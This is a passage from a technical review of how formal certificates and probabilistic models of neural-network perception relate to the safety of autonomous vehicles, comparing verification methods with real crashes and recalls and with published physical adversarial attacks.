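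The probability that a car makes one turn safely is of little use for estimating the risk of a day's driving unless we know how often each kind of turn, obstacle and weather occurs. And even a car with a 0.999 probability of getting through each roundabout safely will fail about once every 50 days if it passes through 20 a day.

### Certificates over many steps

In a later Oxford paper, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) calculate a lower bound on the probability that a vehicle reaches a goal within N steps without first entering an unsafe state, rather than sampling drives. The Bayesian network is a learned model of the vehicle's motion. It predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's command, not from a camera image. The controller, an ordinary neural network, receives the exact state.

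Their method works backwards from the goal:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells. Give cells inside the goal the value 1 and all others the value 0.
2. For each remaining safe cell, bound every command that the controller could give anywhere in the cell.
3. Draw sets of weights for the Bayesian network, and enlarge each into a small box of similar weights. Use bounds like those described earlier for image networks to find where the vehicle could go next, for every state in the cell and every set of weights in the box.
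4. Keep a box only if all these destinations have at least a chosen value v. Multiply v by the probability of the boxes kept, with a small allowance for random noise. The result is the cell's new value.
5. Repeat for the next earlier step, until all N steps are covered.

Suppose that, for 95% of the weight distribution, the vehicle is certain to get from one cell to the goal. That cell gets a value of about 0.95. If a cell further back leads to it with the same certainty, its value is about 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and a cell ten steps away gets about 0.60. Each value is a valid lower bound, but the losses compound with each step, and every rough approximation adds to them. In one experiment, cells directly behind an obstacle got a value of 0, although simulated vehicles went round it safely.

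Wicker and colleagues can also retrain the controller to raise the bound. The table gives averages for starting points close to the goal. A puck is a simple sliding object, and the zigzag course runs between large triangular obstacles.

| Vehicle and course | Original controller, certified | Original controller, simulated | Retrained controller, certified | Retrained controller, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
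| Puck, open course | 0.444 | 0.738 | 0.960 | 0.986 |
| Car, zigzag course | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Hovercraft, open course | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 | 1.00 |

Retraining improved both the puck's driving and what the method can prove about it. The hovercraft already reached its goal in every simulation, so retraining improved only what the method can prove. Each simulated figure comes from 100 runs, so its error is at most 0.14 with 95% confidence, by the sampling bound.

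The certified and simulated figures both describe the learned model of the vehicle, so if that model is wrong, both can be wrong. The calculation also models the network's weights as redrawn at random at every step, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, whereas a real fault usually persists. For example, if uncertainty about the steering produces a sideways error of 10 centimetres per step, equally likely to be left or right, a car whose weights are redrawn at each step will typically be about half a metre off course after 30 steps, while a car that always pulls the same way will be three metres off.

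The method has been applied to a simulated car robot with 25 state variables, but the experiment tested only whether the robot avoided moving away from its goal in a single step. Adding a camera would be much harder because two pictures taken from the same cell can differ in thousands of pixels, and step 2 would have to bound the commands for every picture that could be taken from that cell.

### A parking problem cut into polygons

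Yan, Santos, Norman, Parker and Kwiatkowska instead built the perception network into a mathematical model of the vehicle's decisions. In their paper *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), a vehicle has to find a parking spot in a square area four units wide without knowing its own exact position. A network with one hidden layer of 14 units takes the vehicle's coordinates and outputs which of 16 grid cells it is in. The vehicle chooses its moves using only these outputs.

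The area contains infinitely many positions, so a computer cannot plan for each one. But because the network uses ReLU units, the positions it assigns to each cell form a set of polygons. The whole area splits into 62 polygons, and the network's output is the same everywhere inside each one. Their edges are crooked because the network has learned the grid only approximately.

Two positions that produce the same report can lead to different reports later. Suppose a car on a straight road gets the report "far" when it is more than 10 metres from a crossing and "near" otherwise, and moves 4 metres towards the crossing at each step. Cars at 12 and 17 metres both get "far", but one step later the first is at 8 metres and gets "near", while the second is at 13 metres and still gets "far". A planner therefore has to split the "far" region at 14 metres, and also at 18 metres if it looks two steps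 ahead. The Oxford program makes these splits during the calculation, and only where the plan needs them. The resulting regions follow the network's real boundaries, which a fixed grid would cut across.

The program also keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the vehicle's possible positions, and updates it after each move and report. It then looks for the strategy with the highest expected reward. Each step in the parking spot earns 1,000 points, each step in an obstacle brings a fixed penalty, and the program multiplies points by 0.8 for each step into the future. It calculates lower and upper bounds on the highest expected total and narrows the gap between them.

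In a larger area with 64 cells and four obstacles, the program computed bounds of 343.5964 and 343.5974 in 22 to 35 minutes, depending on how it represented the belief. These bounds match the reward for a vehicle that reaches the spot after 12 moves, stays there and never hits anything, which is 1,000 × 0.8¹² / (1 − 0.8), or 343.597. The plan for this small problem contained up to 1.4 million regions.

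The size of the penalty determines whether the best strategy is also safe. With a penalty of 1,000 in the smaller area, the program produced a strategy that might drive through the obstacle. With 5,000, all the paths shown went round it. For example, a shortcut through the obstacle might bring the vehicle to the spot in four moves instead of six, with a collision on the second move. Arriving early gains 737 points and the collision loses 1,000 × 0.8², or 640, so the shortcut scores higher. With the higher penalty, the collision loses 3,200, and the shortcut scores lower. The program solves the problem correctly in both cases, but it maximises expected points, which can mean accepting a collision to arrive sooner. To rule collisions out, an engineer has to set a high enough penalty or state safety as a separate requirement.

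The reward also depends on perception. The vehicle is penalized when it is actually inside the obstacle, but it earns parking points when the network's output places it in the parking cell. If the network misplaces the edge of that cell, the best strategy may stop the vehicle just outside the real one.

### The pedestrian at the crossing

In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023), the same team added an opponent. A car approaches a crossing, and a pedestrian at the roadside can step forward or back at each moment. The pedestrian knows the full state of the game, including the output of the car's network, and tries to cause a collision. No real pedestrian does this, but a strategy that is safe against this opponent is safe against any pedestrian who moves in the ways the model allows.

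The network predicts whether the pedestrian is unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. Yan and colleagues trained it on PIE, a public collection of street videos with labelled pedestrians. Its input is four numbers giving the pedestrian's position relative to the car at two successive moments, rather than the images themselves. The model therefore assumes that another system has detected the pedestrian and located her correctly every time, the task that the camera certificates discussed earlier have not covered.

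Analysing the preimage shows that the network generally outputs "unlikely" if the pedestrian has stood still or moved away from the road between the two moments. So if a pedestrian waits at the kerb and then runs, the network will usually output "unlikely" until she has moved.

Yan and colleagues found safe strategies for the car in many cases. In one example, the network detected early that the pedestrian was going to cross, and the car slowed down in time. From another starting point, the network detected the pedestrian's intention to cross much later, and the program could not find a strategy that was always safe.

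A late warning matters so much because the car in the model has little room to stop. The pedestrian is at most 10 metres ahead and the crash zone begins at 2.5 metres, which leaves at most 7.5 metres for stopping. The car can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so from 24 km/h it needs 7.4 metres and has to brake almost at once. A car braking hard on a dry road can slow down more than twice as fast, so some of the danger comes from the weak braking assumed in the model. The paper also gives the pedestrian's speed as 4.5 metres per second, which is a run, though 4.5 km/h would be an ordinary walk.

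The program ran for two hours on each version of this problem without closing the gap between its bounds. Points are multiplied by 0.7 for each further step, so a drive without a crash is worth 666.67 points. The best guaranteed value was 620.54, about 46 points lower. One step in the crash zone after five moves, or about a second and a half, subtracts only 200 × 0.7⁵, or 34 points, so the guaranteed value is compatible with a crash that is certain to happen at that moment. The evidence that the strategies shown are safe comes mainly from simulated runs in which the pedestrian walks straight across. Unlike the points score, probabilistic safety as Michelmore and colleagues define it gives a crash at the end of the scenario the same weight as one at the start.

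Another game in the paper shows how a perception error can affect a whole strategy. A robot chases an opponent across a grid of nine cells, using a network to identify its own cell. When the network was badly trained, it repeatedly misidentified the robot's cell. The robot then chose moves suited to the wrong cell and never visited some parts of the grid. The opponent, who knew about the errors, went to one of those parts and stayed there. An accuracy score for the network would not reveal this problem, because it depended on where the errors occurred and how the opponent could use them.

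These models represent a network exactly, including its irregular boundaries, which is their main advantage over sampling. This exactness also limits them to small networks with only a few numerical inputs. Each network must give the same output whenever the world is in the same state. Cameras don't meet this condition, because two pictures taken from the same place differ with light, weather and sensor noise. An exact model would have to include all these influences in the state, and the number of regions would grow far beyond the 1.4 million of the parking problem.

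### DeepDECS

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), from York, Carnegie Mellon and Brasília, model how often the network is wrong. Their method, DeepDECS, is described in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*. It starts with a model of the vehicle that assumes perfect perception. This model is a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. DeepDECS then replaces that assumption with error rates measured on test images, and searches for controllers that still meet the requirements. For example, a robot might need at least a 0.75 probability of completing its mission without a collision, while taking as little time as possible.

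The method also uses certificates while the vehicle is moving. For each input, the system runs one or more checks, such as whether small changes to the input would alter the network's answer. DeepDECS measures error rates separately for inputs that pass and those that fail.

Suppose engineers test a robot's neural network on 1,000 images in which the robot is on a collision course. On 800 of them, the network's output passes the robustness check, and 8 of those outputs are wrongly "clear". Of the 200 outputs that fail the check, 60 are wrongly "clear". A robot that drives on whenever the output is "clear" would do so wrongly in 68 of the 1,000 cases. If it drives on only when the output also passes the check, the number falls to 8, but the robot will sometimes wait when the way is free. DeepDECS calculates how each policy affects the probability of a collision over the whole mission and the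 mission's duration, then offers a choice of controllers that balance the two differently.

This makes good use of a limited kind of proof, because a controller can act on certified answers if they turn out to be correct more often than others. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a further check never makes the best available controller worse, since a controller can always ignore the check. They also prove that if the network can give the same answer and the same check results in two different situations, a controller relying on it cannot meet some requirements that one with perfect perception could. They demonstrate the method in simulations of a mobile robot that has to limit collisions and a system that keeps a driver attentive during automated driving.

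The guarantee assumes that the test images represent what the vehicle will meet and that there are enough of them. The formula for the error rates is exact only for an unlimited number of images. If the network makes no error on 300 images that pass the check, the model uses an error rate of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

The other assumption, built into the Markov chain, is that errors in repeated observations of the same object are independent. If the network misses a hazard 10% of the time, the calculated chance of missing it three times in a row is 0.1%. But as with redundant sensors, a single cause, such as dark clothing, can produce all three misses, so the true chance may be close to 10%. The calculated probability of a collision could then be far too low. A better model would use error rates for sequences of images, which take much more data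 to measure.

The checks also have to finish before the robot acts. The camera certificates described earlier take too long to compute for a moving car, but a warehouse robot that decides only at waypoints has more time.

### Real images in the loop

Engineers can divide a proof that also covers the camera into two parts by using a perception contract, which Yan and colleagues mention among the related methods. A contract is a stated limit on the perception error in each situation. Control engineers prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within the limit, and someone else has to show that the network's error does stay within it.

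A lane-keeping car shows how the control half works. At each step, a camera network measures how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and the controller removes half of the measured distance. If the true distance is e and the measurement is wrong by r, the new distance is

e − 0.5(e + r) = 0.5e − 0.5r.

If e and r are both at most 0.4 metres in either direction, the new distance is also at most 0.4 metres. A car that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre therefore stays within that distance on a drive of any length, even if every measurement is wrong by up to 0.4 metres. This one-line proof covers errors that accumulate, because it holds for the worst error at every step, and it places no restriction on errors that are too small to matter.

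The contract still has to hold for every picture the camera could take from those positions. Tests on real images can support this, but only with a statistical guarantee, and the limit must hold at every step. At ten frames a second, a network that exceeds the limit once in 10,000 frames does so about every 17 minutes on average. One bad frame may do little harm here, because a measurement that is wrong by a metre moves a centred car half a metre to the side, and the next correct measurement halves that distance. But the one-line proof no longer applies, so engineers need another argument to show that such errors do not come in a row.

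A generative model of the kind considered for weather could, in principle, let a proof replace the statistical part. It would produce an image from the car's position and a few numbers that describe the conditions. A verifier could start with a box of possible positions and bound all the images the generator can produce from them, then bound the steering commands that follow. From these bounds it could calculate a new box that contains every position the car could reach. Repeating the calculation would cover a whole manoeuvre. The result would depend on the generator, just as Michelmore and colleagues' estimates depend on their simulator.

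Loose bounds cause more trouble in a loop than for a single image, because each box is the starting point for the next. If every step makes the box 10% wider, a box 10 centimetres wide grows to about 1.7 metres after 30 steps, or three seconds at ten frames a second. The proof then fails, even though the car may never have left the middle of its lane. A controller that pulls the car firmly back to the centre helps, since it shrinks the box while the approximation enlarges it. The verifier can also split the box into smaller ones, but each one needs its own bounds on the images and steering at every later step.

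## Do certified perturbations resemble the hazards that cause crashes?

Every proof described so far covers a set of perturbations that a researcher chose, such as small changes to all pixels, a patch on a sign or a number of missing lidar points. Crash reports can be used to check whether these choices match what goes wrong on the road, because investigators use the vehicle's logs to find out what its sensors recorded, how its software interpreted the data and what the car did.

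### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

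Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
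| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The changing labels were so harmful because the tracking software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so it could not detect that the pedestrian had been moving steadily across the road. The system treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

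The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and in that case the software was designed to slow the car gently and sound an alert rather than brake hard. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

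Even with the wrong label, a correct prediction of her path when the label first changed to "bicycle" could still have saved her. The car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact, going by the recorded speeds, and it needed about 42 metres to stop under Uber's own limits on braking.

A robustness certificate for one of these lidar scans would have covered altered versions of that scan, but the labels changed between scans as the car approached. A certificate could also have proved that a wrong label was robust, for instance that "other" would remain the label after the loss of 100 points. A stable label didn't ensure a correct path prediction either, because while the system continued to classify her as a vehicle, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

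Both the FUN2MODEL report on CORDIS and Wicker and Kwiatkowska's lidar paper cite this death as motivation. The lidar paper studies one of the recorded problems, unstable labels, but its networks for real lidar data classify only isolated objects and have no pedestrian class. Some later Oxford work is more relevant to the other causes. The parking program by Yan and colleagues carries information from one report to the next, whereas Uber's tracker discarded its history. Their crossing game allows for a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, but it assumes that the car recognizes the pedestrian, which Uber's system failed to do in Tempe. The warnings that Michelmore and colleagues tested would have done little to help an operator who was looking at her phone. None of these methods would have revealed the one-second delay unless an engineer had included it in the model.

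### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The most detailed account is an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise commissioned and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

The taxi detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for one, and the taxi kept its speed. Tracking became intermittent as she tumbled over the Nissan. The taxi finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), half a mile per hour below its peak speed.

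Sources disagree on whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent's summary concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan's impact. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) cites a page of the same analysis for the finding that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The figures fit this finding better. When she entered the lane, she was 6.6 metres ahead of the taxi, which was travelling at 8.2 metres per second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, stopping in time would have required a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, which a car can achieve on a dry road.

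The second movement had a different cause. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for collision detection picked up little of the pedestrian except a raised leg. The software calculated the point of impact from its poor estimate of her position and classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of staying put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software failed to detect this because of an error in its map. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres), until slipping wheels triggered a stop.

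Of these crashes, this one most resembles a point-removal attack, because the car's own body blocked most of the sensors' view of her. A certificate that her classification would stay the same despite the missing points would not have helped, because after a collision the software treats every object that is not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent therefore found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the second movement. The software misjudged her position, so a certificate that bounded her estimated position despite the missing points would have been relevant, but the point-removal certificates described earlier cover only the class of an isolated object.

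Koopman also criticises the decision to move at all without asking remote staff, given that the taxi had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its remedy was a software change that would have kept the taxi stationary.

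### Tesla in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision and perceives the road only through cameras. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating how FSD behaves in poor visibility.

The regulator closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to the opening notice (NHTSA, 2026). The inquiry concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle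 ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis suggested that an update to its software for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear conditions, and requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA had not announced a conclusion on whether the cars are defective.

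Poor visibility is much closer to an image perturbation than anything in the Tempe or San Francisco crashes. But glare, like the passing cloud discussed earlier, changes the pixels far more than a pixel-norm certificate allows. The haze formula in *DeepCert* suits fog better, and the sunbeam that Björklund and colleagues tested on one stop sign suits glare better. Neither result covers a detector that has to find a car in a whole road scene or the alert that the driver should have received.

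### Recalls of driverless taxis

Waymo, which operates the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has issued several recalls since late 2025. The official recall descriptions are useful because they often show whether the car failed to detect a hazard or detected it and responded badly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road may slow but not stop after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. In both recalls,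 the cars had at least begun to respond to the hazard. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy for the flooding defect.

Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. The Washington Times (2026) reports six cases around Phoenix in April of taxis passing ramp-closure signs and entering construction zones, and seven taxis driving between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the taxis failed to recognise the construction zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

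The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the incidents caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide, and the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

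### Would a certificate have covered the failure?

The table shows whether each of three kinds of certificate would cover the failures recorded in these cases. "No" means that the certificate would not cover the failure, even if a verifier could compute that certificate for a full-sized detector.

| Case | Pixel norm | Patch | Point removal | Was the fault in perception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | No | No | No, labels changed between scans | Partly; also path prediction, delayed braking and supervision |
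| Cruise, first impact | No | No | No | Partly; also failure to foresee the Nissan's collision |
| Cruise, dragging | No | No | Only if it bounded position | Partly; also the map and the rule for pulling over |
| Tesla, poor visibility | No | At most, glare over a small area | Does not apply, cameras only | Largely, including the failure to notice poor visibility |
| Waymo, school buses | No | No | No | Apparently not, cars had stopped or were stopping |
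| Waymo, floods | No | No | No | Mostly not, the car could detect the water |
| Waymo, closed lanes | No | No | No | Possibly, or in setting priorities |
| Waymo, police signals | No | No | No | Unclear |

None of these reports attributes a failure to an attacker or to a tiny change in the input. Several failures involve scenes that the designers had not handled properly, such as a person crossing away from a crosswalk or a pedestrian under the car. A perturbation set built around ordinary recorded scenes would not contain these scenes.

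This comparison may understate the value of certificates, because a log shows which label a network gave but not how close it came to giving another. The labels in Tempe may have changed because each scan lay near a boundary between classes. If so, a small perturbation could have changed the label just as the next scan did. Engineers could check this by running the network on the saved scans and measuring its margins. If the margins were small, low robustness would have been a warning sign before the crash, even though no certificate covered the crash itself.

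### From a fooled network to a changed journey

Attack studies usually count a success when a network gives the wrong answer for one image, but whether the car then does anything dangerous depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (ICCV 2023) tested this with stop signs altered so that detectors miss them. None of the representative earlier attacks made the complete simulated driving system break a traffic rule. One reason was that their designers had not considered how large a sign appears at each distance as the car approaches, or how the vehicle moves and brakes. An attack designed for the whole system raised the violation rate by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since the earlier attacks caused no violations.

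*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2025 paper from the security conference NDSS, tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system but did not carry over to others, so overall success rates were much lower than the academic results had suggested. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that many commercial systems store a sign once they detect it and treat it as valid until the car has passed it.

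Remembering detections from earlier frames makes it harder to hide a sign from the car. Suppose an altered sign is invisible to the detector in 95% of frames, the car records 60 frames on its approach, and errors are independent. The detector then has a 0.95^60, or about 5%, chance of missing the sign in every frame. But memory also makes it easier to fake a sign. If a fake sign is convincing in only 5% of frames and one detection is enough, it fools the car in about 95% of approaches. Real errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, which makes hiding a sign easier and faking one harder than these figures suggest.

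Other attacks do change how the vehicle drives. The object described in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* caused a collision in every simulated run with an industry-grade driving system. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021) reports that patterns on the road surface can mislead a production lane-keeping system, with success rates above 97.5%. The attack takes about 0.9 seconds on average, which is less than a typical driver's reaction time. Lane keeping has less protection than sign recognition because each estimate of the lane feeds almost directly into the steering. McAfee researchers showed in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that a small alteration to a 35 mph sign made a 2016 Tesla on a real road start accelerating towards 85 mph. Newer versions of the camera system did not make the same mistake.

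A vehicle may tolerate the errors of an uncertified network, as in most of the stop-sign tests. A certificate can be valuable where one wrong output has immediate consequences, but all these attacks use visible objects or markings, so a certificate that covers only small changes in pixel values would not cover them. Patch certificates are a better match if they cover a large enough area and every frame of the vehicle's approach.

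### What small-perturbation proofs are good for

Supporters of small-perturbation proofs have a reasonable argument that does not depend on these crashes. If changing a few pixel values makes a network classify a red light as green, the network has not learned what its designers intended, and they should know this before using it. The traffic-light experiment supports this argument, although an attack search was enough to find the weakness, and a proof is needed only to rule such weaknesses out.

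Proofs could also cover sensor noise, which affects every image, if the ball is large enough. Suppose noise shifts each colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph by a random amount with a standard deviation of one colour step. After rounding, about 38 of the 3,072 values would change by more than two steps, so virtually every noisy version would lie outside an L∞ ball of radius 2/255. That ball contains most noisy versions only if the standard deviation is below roughly half a step. Cameras are noisier than usual at night, when detection is already difficult. Testing random noisy copies is often more practical than a worst-case proof for this kind of perturbation.

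Certificates rule out attacks that alter the digital image by no more than the certified amount. But an attacker who can alter the camera's data has little reason to stop at two colour steps, since nobody in a driverless car is comparing the picture with the road. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) similarly notes that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could simply cover it or knock it down. The certified limit makes most sense where another safeguard, such as a check for tampering, would catch larger changes.

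The most important claim for road safety is that robustness to small perturbations predicts robustness to natural change. There is good evidence for this when the change is noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) finds a close link, in theory and in experiments, between a network's errors on randomly noisy images and its vulnerability to small attacks, and suggests that robustness to both should improve together.

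The link does not hold for all weather. According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), training against attacks made networks more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Noise changes fine detail, whereas fog alters brightness smoothly over large areas, so a network that learns to ignore fine detail may rely more on the information that fog removes. Similarly, in the proofs by Paterson and colleagues, tolerance of pixel changes poorly predicted tolerance of haze.

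*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), the broadest test, evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and compared artificial changes, including attacks, with naturally occurring differences between sets of photographs. Robustness to the artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to the natural ones after adjusting for each network's ordinary accuracy. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, which improved robustness to natural changes in several cases but left much of the loss in accuracy. The networks classified photographs of objects rather than controlling cars, so these results do not directly measure performance on the road.

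## What can a certificate contribute to a vehicle's safety case?

A safety case links a broad claim about a vehicle to specific evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a common notation of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Engineers use arguments to divide it into narrower and narrower claims until test results, analyses or proofs support each one directly. Any assumption that a step relies on becomes a side-claim that needs its own evidence.

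For a driverless car, one branch might look like this:

1. The car is acceptably safe on the streets of a named city, in daylight and rain, at up to 30 mph.
2. Failures of perception make it hit a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours.
3. It misses a visible pedestrian for more than half a second at most once in 1,000 hours.
4. Its detector gives the right answer on a stated share of frames in the expected conditions.
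5. The detector's answer stays the same when noise changes each pixel value by up to two colour steps.

A robustness certificate is evidence for claim 5. It helps to support claim 4 only when combined with four other claims, which the certificate does not establish: that the answer for the unaltered image was right, that real noise stays within two steps, that the certified images represent the city's streets, and that the car's processor performs the same computation the verifier analysed.

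The limits in claims 2 and 3 come from hazard analysis. Dong and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They take each flow of data between the robot's parts, apply guide words such as "wrong value" and "too late", and record each deviation's possible causes and consequences. For instance, a wrong label from the object detector could bring the robot too close to a pipeline. A fault tree then connects such causes to the accident, which lets engineers convert a tolerable accident rate into a limit for each component.

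In the car example, suppose tracking, fusion and planning prevent a collision in all but one of every 10,000 half-second misses. A limit of one collision per 10 million hours then allows one such miss per 1,000 hours. This calculation doesn't hold if a common cause, such as heavy rain, makes several steps fail together.

### Thirty-six wrong frames an hour

Suppose 90% of a camera's frames are both certified and correctly classified, and the network misclassifies 1% of the rest. At 10 frames a second, the camera records 36,000 frames an hour. The remaining 10% is 3,600 frames, of which the network misclassifies 36.

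An ordinary test would give the same 0.1% error rate without any certificates. A better verifier would not reduce the number of errors either. If it raised the certified share to 99% and the network stayed the same, the same 36 errors would be among the 360 uncertified frames, and the error rate in that group would rise from 1% to 10%. Unlike an ordinary test, the certificates show that small changes to the certified frames would not have caused further errors.

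| Input to the calculation | Does a certificate supply it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is stable around a frame | Yes | Nothing, for the stated perturbation set |
| The answer is correct | No | A label for the frame |
| The 90% share will hold in future driving | No | A model of expected driving conditions, or a representative sample |
| 1% of the other frames are wrong | No | Labelled frames from the same conditions |
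| A wrong frame leads to a collision | No | Evidence about tracking, fusion, planning and braking |

As with the two pedestrian detectors compared earlier, 36 errors an hour matter much less if they are scattered than if they come in three runs of 12, because a tracker can bridge scattered errors. The claim about the whole vehicle therefore depends as much on the later steps as on the network.

### Weighting robustness by how often inputs occur

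The group around Xiaowei Huang and Xingyu Zhao at Liverpool has tried to get from local robustness to a claim like number 4. Huang was the first author of the Oxford paper that introduced DLV. The Liverpool method estimates λ, the probability that a network misclassifies the next random input. It divides all possible inputs into m small cells and calculates

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The probabilities Opᵢ make up the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system.

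An example with three large cells shows how the weights affect λ. Suppose 70% of frames show clear conditions, 25% rain and 5% low sun, and the network misclassifies 0.1%, 1% and 20% of them respectively. Then λ is 0.0007 + 0.0025 + 0.01, or about 1.3%. An unweighted average of the three error rates would be 7%. For the same network, λ rises to 2.3% if low sun accounts for 10% of frames and clear conditions for 65%.

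Dong and colleagues carry out the calculation in four steps:

1. Choose cells smaller than the distance between recorded examples of different classes, so that each cell should have only one true label.
2. Estimate the operational profile from recorded data, on the assumption that inputs close to many recorded ones are more likely.
3. Classify random inputs from each cell and count the errors. Recorded examples supply the true label. If a cell has none, the label is the network's own most common answer there. If a cell has examples of different classes, assume that the network is always wrong in it.
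4. Add up the weighted results and calculate their uncertainty.

Photographs have far too many cells for this. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, estimate the profile from those lists, and test only a random selection of cells. For the underwater robot, they reduce each 256-by-256-pixel image to eight numbers. They report that the compressed images keep the essential features of the objects and blur the background. In a street scene, that background could easily include a distant pedestrian.

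Formal proof can replace the sampling in step 3. If a verifier proves the network correct on part of a cell, Dong and colleagues suggest the proven share as a cautious value for λᵢ. This must be a slip. Since λᵢ measures failure, the cautious value is the unproved share.

For images, a proof has to cover the whole cell to be useful, because a partial proof gets almost no credit under this rule. The cells for handwritten digits extend 0.3 either way in each of 784 pixel values, so a proof that reached 0.29 would cover (0.29/0.3)^784 of the cell, or about three trillionths. The cells for small colour photographs have a radius of 0.1, about 13 times the radius of 2/255 at which verifiers competed in 2026.

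### Do the assumptions hold?

The method can be compared with ordinary testing on three artificial data sets, whose inputs are points in a square.

| Data set | Error on test data | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

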